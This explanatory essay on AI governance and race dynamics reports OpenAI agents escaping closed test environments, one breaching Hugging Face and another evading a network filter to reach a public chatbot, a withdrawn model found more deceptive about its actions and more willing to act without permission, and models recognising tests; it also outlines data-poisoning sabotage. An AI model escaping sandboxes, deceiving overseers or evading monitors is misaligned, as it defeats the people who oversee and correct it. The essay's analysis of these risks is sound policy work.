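In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and receive rewards. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security requirements caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. OpenAI also moved safety work into its new secure environments before other research,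 so the interruption affected some projects more than others.

Anthropic did not join OpenAI in pausing. It argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped. Its task was to identify a person using an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that it had cut the models off from the internet. The wider pause therefore lasted eleven days at most. OpenAI said it would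 never resume training the model that had escaped, and losing that run may have set it back more than the pause did.

During the same weeks, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that tests had found the model more deceptive about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go ahead without permission.

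OpenAI's public position did not visibly suffer from the September pause. GPT-6 Astra was within two points of first place on Artificial Analysis's general index in late October, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, maintain that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they give no figure. They could be right despite these rankings, which don't show where OpenAI would have been without the pause. If its software was doubling every three months, eleven days of lost progress would have left it about 8% worse than it would otherwise have been, a difference too small to see in an index on which the leading models are often one or two points apart. If software doubled every eleven days, as Forethought expects after automation, an identical pause would halve the quality of OpenAI's software relative to a rival that kept going.

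Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which had the best public model at the time, could reciprocate by releasing no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own models or another company caught up with Claude Opus 5.5. Restraint between two companies is hard to sustain when a third hasn't agreed to it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook Opus 5.5 within about a month, so Anthropic would have had little reason to keep waiting even if it had accepted the proposal.

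### A common limit on capability

If every developer had to stop at the same point, careful ones would no longer fall behind careless ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit on 22 November. Developers would promise not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would check, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

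Altman and Brockman expanded the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

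Their main measure is perplexity, another way of expressing the pretraining loss that OpenAI had just published. A perplexity of ten means that a model predicting the next piece of text is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity that applies to every developer.

A limit that applies equally to every developer can still change who is first. If the leader reaches the limit in January, a follower reaches it in March, and the conditions for lifting it are met in June, both resume from the same level. The leader then loses its two-month advantage unless it used the wait to develop better methods or acquire more chips. This gives the leader a reason to oppose the limit and followers a reason to support it, regardless of their views on safety.

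Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published figures for Claude, but argued that pretraining loss is a poor basis for a limit. His main reason is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index:

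| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The first three models differ by 22 points although their losses are almost identical. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

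Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure, because a number stops being a good measure once people have a reason to aim for it. A limit on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning, and badly designed training tasks can teach an agent to chase scores or acquire unwanted goals. In Anthropic's tests, models with larger pretraining runs have shown less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan warns that models have also become better at recognising tests, so part of this improvement may only reflect how they behave when they recognise one.

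Companies' figures are also hard to compare, as Mowshowitz points out, because companies process text differently and use different data. A regulator would need a common test text that no developer had trained on, whereas OpenAI tested on its own code.

Kaplan's example is convincing against a limit based on loss alone. But Altman and Brockman propose using perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the two companies are closer to agreement than the exchange suggests. Kaplan also concedes part of OpenAI's case, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. Pretraining loss may therefore work better as a warning that a model is becoming hard to monitor than as a measure of everything it can do.

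A rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Kaplan revealed that Anthropic trained most of them with fewer calculations than that, and some with far fewer. He would rather combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the companies.

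The measure used to set a limit on AI development can affect which AI system first becomes superhuman. A developer that makes most of its progress through reinforcement learning would reach a perplexity limit later than an equally capable one that relies on pretraining. Each company therefore has an incentive to favour the measure under which its rivals would have to stop first.

### How Washington has treated individual developers

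While the companies debated common rules, the US government dealt with them one at a time. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The White House refused, and Anthropic complied even though the government's legal authority was unclear, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. He quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who warns that informal decisions can be worse than formal rules because they favour well-connected companies.

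The most forceful intervention came on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers to ban all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for every customer, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). The government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the flaw was narrow and the risks no different from those of models already on the market. The Wall Street Journal reported that the order followed concerns Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House.

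Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI also held back a model, limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. The same day, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Altman did not object to safety testing but complained about "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

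CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by July officials were deciding which companies could use new models early. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that companies cooperate voluntarily. That is formally correct, since the president's executive order of 2 June set up only a voluntary review, and Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* confirms that Congress had passed no federal framework to make it compulsory. But a company that has seen the government shut down a rival's product may not feel free to refuse.

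In these cases, a government treated developers differently, giving Anthropic a binding order and OpenAI a request. Neither intervention visibly changed which company led. Even without Fable 5, Anthropic had the best model on sale, and it still led the general index in July. The restrictions on OpenAI also came so soon after the order to Anthropic that they may have cancelled part of any advantage OpenAI gained from it.

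Most of the restrictions affected sales. The ban on foreign employees could have done more to change which AI system first becomes superhuman, because Anthropic's researchers use its models to build the next ones. Two weeks without the best model would slow them a little in 2026, but could slow them a great deal once AI does most of the research. No published figures show how much work Anthropic lost.

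Cases in which government favour put a developer in the lead are harder to find. Early access decisions and contracts could in principle do so, but the interventions of 2026 were mostly attempts to contain cybersecurity risks, and they affected whichever company had just released a powerful model. Such a policy tends to slow the leader even if officials do not favour any company.

### Three bills in Congress

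By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what else the regulator could do, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
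|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block one model | Yes | Yes, and no release without approval | Yes, with emergency orders available almost at once |
| Conditions on the system | No binding federal standards | Whatever approval requires | Federal safety standards and human oversight |
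| Power to slow all developers | None specified | None specified | Limits on growth in capabilities or in the resources behind it |
| Status | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |

None of the three openly lets officials favour a developer, but the MONITOR Act's approvals would give them some opportunity to. If a regulator approved one company's model in a week and its rival's in a month, the first company would have three extra weeks of sales. The SAFE AI Act could also lead courts to penalise individual developers, because it would make them liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

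The SAFE AI Act is the only one that deals directly with AI self-improvement. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of the company's research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

A speed limit would let the leading developer keep its place, whereas the fixed ceiling that OpenAI proposes would make it wait for its followers. In the example of two developers three months apart, the gap grew from 2× to 256× when the leader automated its research. If CAISI had allowed no more than one doubling every three months, the leader would still have been three months ahead, but the gap would have stayed at 2×. The leader therefore has less reason to resist a speed limit than a ceiling. The smaller gap would also give it less power over its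 followers while it is ahead.

The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. If AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, the emergency orders might be the only part available in time.

The plan may also never pass. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), released by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office on 19 November, presented it as bipartisan, but Maloy is its only Republican backer. The FRONTIER Act has lost Republican support. Representative Jay Obernolte and two other Republicans were among its sponsors when his office announced it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version would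 have overridden new state laws on auditing and incident reports, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The revised version would not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. In September President Trump dismissed the companies' calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

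Anthropic has circulated a narrower bill. Under it, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Requiring a court's approval would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but it would take longer than sending a letter from the Commerce Department. The bill covers only developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, so it would not apply to a start-up whose AI improved itself rapidly on a small budget.

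### Systems that stay inside the company

A rule that applies only once a company releases a model can take effect after superhuman AI already exists. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and uses it to do research. By March, that model has helped build a superhuman successor. The company submits the January model for approval in April, and the regulator spends 30 days testing it. The regulator has followed the rule exactly, but the superhuman system had already existed for a month when the testing began.

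If the MONITOR Act's approvals covered only releases, the act would miss models that a company uses internally without releasing them. The voluntary review under the president's executive order has the same gap. OpenAI's plan for complying with existing laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is similarly limited. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases involving attempts to evade oversight.

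The gap between released and unreleased models already affects what outsiders can see. METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's progress had accelerated 1.9-fold, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared.

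A company also keeps most of what it has learned when a release is blocked. OpenAI never sold GPT-6.1 Astra, but it hopes to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

An overseer therefore has to check models before developers use them internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from there to customers. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well. Kaplan suggests that developers wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. Unlike a delay to sales, this wait would slow self-improvement, but it would also bring back the problem of rivals that don't wait.

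For now, most of these checks depend on the companies. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that covers models in training as well as those on sale. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a review by independent board members by 31 January 2027. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and names no supervising agency. If an auditor discovered that an internal model had become superhuman, the company's own board would decide under the accord whether to stop.

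## Rivalry and agreements between states

A regulator can stop every developer in its own country, but it has no power over developers abroad. To deal with foreign rivals, a government can pool its country's chips and researchers in one national project, sabotage another country's project, or agree with other governments to hold back together. Any of these could do more than a delayed product release to change which country builds the first superhuman system, though the rival's response may cancel the gain.

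### One national project

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose this kind of race but first set out the assumptions behind it:

- AGI is technically feasible soon. They mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every field, which is close to the capability threshold.
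- A country that controls it while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to dominate all others.
- National security depends on which country gains that advantage.
- Some other country is already racing or soon will be.

Supporters add that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing down would also slow their work.

Centralising development in a single national project would pool the companies' chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s, 2.7 times what OpenAI had alone. By Gan's square-root rule, a project with all of those chips would do research about 1.6 times as fast as OpenAI. It could also combine the three companies' unpublished methods, and it would remove their temptation to cut safety to beat one another. However, a merger would take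 time, and three teams trying different ideas may discover things that one team would miss. A national project would leave only one American developer, but another country might still develop superhuman AI first.

China could respond with its own project, and it might gain more from pooling because it has more developers and they are smaller. Suppose the largest American developer has 16 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one. If America pools its three leaders, it multiplies its largest developer's compute by 2.7, while China multiplies its own by five if it pools five developers of equal size. The gap then shrinks from sixteenfold to about ninefold. On the Institute for Progress's figures, that would shorten the American lead by roughly three months.

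Whether China would do this without provocation is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in Chinese rhetoric or investment for the claim that China was racing. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the fourth assumption is false, but an American crash programme could make it true by convincing Beijing that it had to race too.

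A rival might also try to stop the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical compound in the American desert, filled with chips that the government has requisitioned. Satellites could easily observe it, and many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The paper argues that China would probably not wait quietly for it to succeed. One of the paper's authors, Alexandr Wang, is now Meta's chief AI officer.

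### Sabotage as a deterrent

A project of this kind threatens other countries whether or not it goes to plan. If its builders lose control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if they keep control, their rivals may be at their mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would rather disable the project than let it finish. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works in three steps:

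1. *Detect.* Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building. At most AI companies, Hendrycks and colleagues think, a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would give spies enough access.
2. *Threaten.* Each state makes clear which projects it would regard as a bid for dominance, and how it would respond.
3. *Disable.* The response starts with covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data so that the finished model disappoints. If that fails, a state can openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply by computer, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

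Hardening a project against rivals would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival could also sabotage it during construction.

If every leading country can disable the others' projects, none can reach superhuman AI first by racing ahead. The first such system would have to be one that rivals had either inspected and accepted or failed to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence, though they don't expect or want the standoff to last for decades.

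If only one side can sabotage the other, sabotage can change which side develops superhuman AI first. If the victim learns only at the end of a three-month training run that it was sabotaged, it can lose as much time as if a regulator had stopped its research for three months.

Detection may be harder than the theory assumes. A nuclear test site is easy to recognise, but a data centre where AI is improving itself may look the same from outside as one that serves customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is keeping to the rules. Governments may also react too slowly. If software doubles every eleven days, as in the earlier example, a government that takes a month to act on an intelligence report will face a much more advanced system than the one reported. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and hardware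 will eventually let developers advance without huge data centres, so deterrence could slow progress but probably not halt it permanently.

It may also be unclear who carried out an attack, or whether there was one, because training runs often go wrong by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it helps saboteurs avoid detection, but deterrence works only if the victim knows it is being punished. A developer that blames sabotage on a bug will start again, and it may also mistake an accident for sabotage and retaliate against a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which would make the threat clearer but would not help a victim identify the attacker.

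The most serious objection to threatening attacks on a rival's AI projects concerns escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks have seldom done severe, targeted damage even in wartime, and that AI may make frontier projects much better at fixing their own security flaws. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They think war would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, and recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat would therefore be least believable early on, when there was still plenty of time to carry it out.

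MAIM gives good reasons to expect states to interfere with a rival's national project, but not to expect the interference to succeed. A government that relied on interference to prevent a rival from coming first would need its spies to recognise the decisive project in time.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

An agreement to hold back would avoid these dangers if states kept it, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that they would. Armed forces want many of the capabilities that make AI dangerous, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether a state that cares only about itself could ever prefer to pause. Two of these researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly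 agree that it will be safe.

Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, with disastrous results for both. A pausing state takes no such risk but moves more slowly. It can still win, so a "pause" here is closer to slow and careful development than to a permanent stop. The choice depends on four quantities:

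- Δ is the frontrunner's lead.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win.
- σ is the uncertainty about the technology.

When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

If only one state races, its odds of winning rise by a factor of e^(0.15/σ). From this, Roussel and colleagues derive how high C must be before each state prefers to pause. The laggard joins a frontrunner that is pausing if

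C ≥ (W/0.15) · (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) · P − 1.

The frontrunner pauses even while the laggard races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) · (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) · (1 − P) − 1.

In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with a lead of 0.2 and uncertainty of 0.1, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. If the frontrunner pauses alone, the laggard's chance rises from 12% to 38%.

Now suppose both states consider losing control three times as bad as a safe win is good. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can pause too and keep a 12% chance of a safe win, worth 0.12. If the laggard races instead, it has a 38% chance of victory. Each victory is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.40 on average, which makes racing worth 0.15, so the laggard races.

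The frontrunner can foresee this and still do better by pausing. Pausing leaves it with a 62% chance of a safe win and a 6% chance that the laggard causes a disaster, which together are worth about 0.45. Racing would be worth only about 0.30, because the frontrunner would probably win and would then run the 15% risk itself.

If losing control is instead four times as bad as a safe win is good, racing is worth only 0.09 to the laggard, so it pauses as well. The whole range of outcomes for this lead is:

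| Cost of losing control (C) | Frontrunner | Laggard | Chance that the laggard is first | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.35 | Races | Races | 12% | 15% |
| 1.35 to 3.56 | Pauses | Races | 38% | 6% |
| Above 3.56 | Pauses | Pauses | 12% | 0% |

A joint pause leaves the odds of coming first exactly where they were, and only a one-sided pause shifts them between the two countries.

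The point at which both states pause falls if winning matters less. It drops from 3.56 to about 2.2 when W is 0.7, which makes a rival's safe win worth 0.3 instead of nothing. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, lowers it to about 1.6, because a sprint then does less to improve a state's chances. σ measures how far luck can outweigh a lead or a sprint. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether a superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always builds one.

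Trust matters most when neither state has a lead. In that case, with the original values of W and σ and any C between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to match the other's choice to pause or race. Both would be better off if both paused, but each will pause only if it believes the other will. In that range, inspections and diplomacy could change the outcome without changing what either state wants.

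The model leaves out cheating, third countries and any chance to reconsider. It also assumes that a pause removes the whole risk, which makes pausing look better than it may be. The model's most important input is how much harm governments think a loss of control would do. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see it as more harmful, and cite open letters from scientists, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. But this evidence mostly shows what scientists and the public think, and a government gives up little by signing a declaration.

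President Trump indicated the American view more directly in September 2026. He told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at six to seven months. In the model, a large lead gives the frontrunner *more* reason to pause, since it can go slowly and probably still win. A large lead also makes the laggard harder to persuade, because it has little chance of winning if it pauses.

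Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with a simpler game. They start with payoffs that supporters of a race might accept. Only the order of the numbers matters. If neither country races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country then does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

They think these numbers understate the dangers of a race and overstate the prize. They lower the payoff to 1 each if both countries race, and to 3 for a country that races alone. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, though it still does better to race if its rival does (1 instead of 0).

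The argument therefore depends on what the rival will do, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that a state can influence this. Racing makes a rival more likely to race. An enforceable agreement, with penalties that outweigh what a state loses by complying, would make carefulness a competitive advantage. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, which many supporters of a race believe is true of China. Leonard Dung also co-wrote the moratorium model and Rendall's paper, so the fact that all three agree is not independent confirmation.

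### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit its development. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' written statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about superhuman systems.

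An incident channel could help with attribution, but it can't change which country is ahead. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents broke into several websites in 2026, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

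Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported a broader remark by Xi, that the two countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their summaries of the meeting (Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*).

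The Shenzhen understanding would not affect which AI system first becomes superhuman, even if both countries kept to it. It restricts how armed forces use AI, and a developer could build a superhuman system without breaking it. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. The American measure that week most likely to affect which system comes first was the Commerce Department's move on 16 November to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips.

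### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to set common standards without the two leading powers. On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists ten companies that signed with them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The French government did, however, list US Treasury Secretary Bessent among the participants. Two weeks later President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

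The developers promised to disclose known risks, build shutdown mechanisms and let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems. The evaluations are to cover loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons, and governments and companies will share warnings of serious incidents (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026)). All of this is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

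The Paris Call could make the first superhuman system safer if one of its signatories builds it. The call probably has very little effect on which developer gets there first, and its sponsors may not want the effect it does have. OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Google did not, so Google would benefit if outside evaluations ever delayed the signatories by a few weeks.

In a video message reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets. If the European Union adopted this condition, Google and the Chinese developers would have to comply or lose European revenue that could pay for chips. That could affect which AI system first becomes superhuman, but only if a company refused the principles and lost a large amount of sales as a result.

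Macron's message was for a summit in Barbados that the United Nations co-hosted. When the summit closed on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

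The chip pools would not bring new countries into contention. A UN-backed scientific panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else (iTnews' *UN chief warns AI outpacing oversight*). A framework with real oversight could matter more, because inspectors trusted by both Washington and Beijing would provide the verification a joint pause needs. But Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Even if governments met his deadline, the framework would not be ready until November 2027, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers that year.

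## What reaching the threshold first would settle

An AI framework that governments finish a year after the first superhuman system appears could still be useful, but only if people can still correct the system's mistakes or restrain its owner. If they can, it also matters less which system is first, so governments and investors can achieve less by changing the order.

### The first-mover effect

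Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, described a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome for everyone depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to pass some key threshold of intelligence. This assumes that an unfriendly first system can wipe out humanity, and that a friendly one, meaning one whose goals are reliably good for people, can prevent a hostile system from arising or doing harm.

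He gave three examples:

- A system improves itself to superintelligence within weeks, and no other project is close enough behind to interfere.
- Two AIs are almost level. One works out how proteins fold three days before the other and reaches nanotechnology, the ability to build machines out of single molecules, six hours before it. It uses those hours to disable its rival.
- The first AI to take over the internet's computers keeps other AIs out, then halts or slows other projects through economic pressure, blackmail or covert action.

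The three thresholds differ, and none is quite the capability threshold. A system might begin to improve itself rapidly before it became superhuman across the board, so the developer that matters most could be the first to automate AI research, even if another company later had the first broadly superhuman system. In a later book, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *ai ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that nobody knows what the point of no return is or when it will come.

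Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 can predict the shapes of most proteins, but the nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's protein example has not followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who imagined a general intelligence that could also design new proteins and persuade or pay somebody to mix them. But it shows that solving one famous problem first can bring very little power if many other steps remain.

Yudkowsky argues from nature that humans are only slightly different from chimpanzees, yet have all the technology because they passed the key thresholds a little earlier. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to a similar argument by Bostrom. Davis pointed out that brains had grown far more in size and complexity before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. Yudkowsky and Davis could both be right if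 most increases in intelligence change little and a few change a great deal. It would then be hard to tell beforehand which kind the next increase would be.

### Who has to succeed

Yudkowsky also sorted strategies for reducing AI risk by how many people must cooperate. Some strategies fail if even one small group defects, and he considered these unworkable. Others need a majority, such as most legislators or most countries, and can succeed if their supporters have decades to work. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, determination and money. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising $100 million is far easier than changing global politics. But a one-gigawatt data-centre campus now costs about 450 times that much, so few groups could still carry out a local strategy at the frontier.

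Which strategy can work depends on what AI systems turn out to be able to do:

| What the systems can do | Who has to build a friendly system |
|---|---|
| The first system can't cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of friendly systems can protect people from a few hostile ones | Most developers |
| The first system can't cause a catastrophe by itself, and one friendly system plus human institutions can fend off any number of hostile ones | One developer, not necessarily the first |
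| The first system can destroy humanity if it is hostile and protect humanity if it is friendly | The first developer |
| One hostile system can destroy humanity despite the friendly ones, and no system can stop people from building more | Every developer, indefinitely |

Yudkowsky compared the last case to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. If each new system had a 2% chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile system among the first 50 would be 64%. He thought this case unlikely and expected the third, because he believed sharp jumps in intelligence were probable. He also thought it safer to prepare for a jump than for slow progress, because a system that stays friendly through a sudden jump should also stay friendly if progress is gradual.

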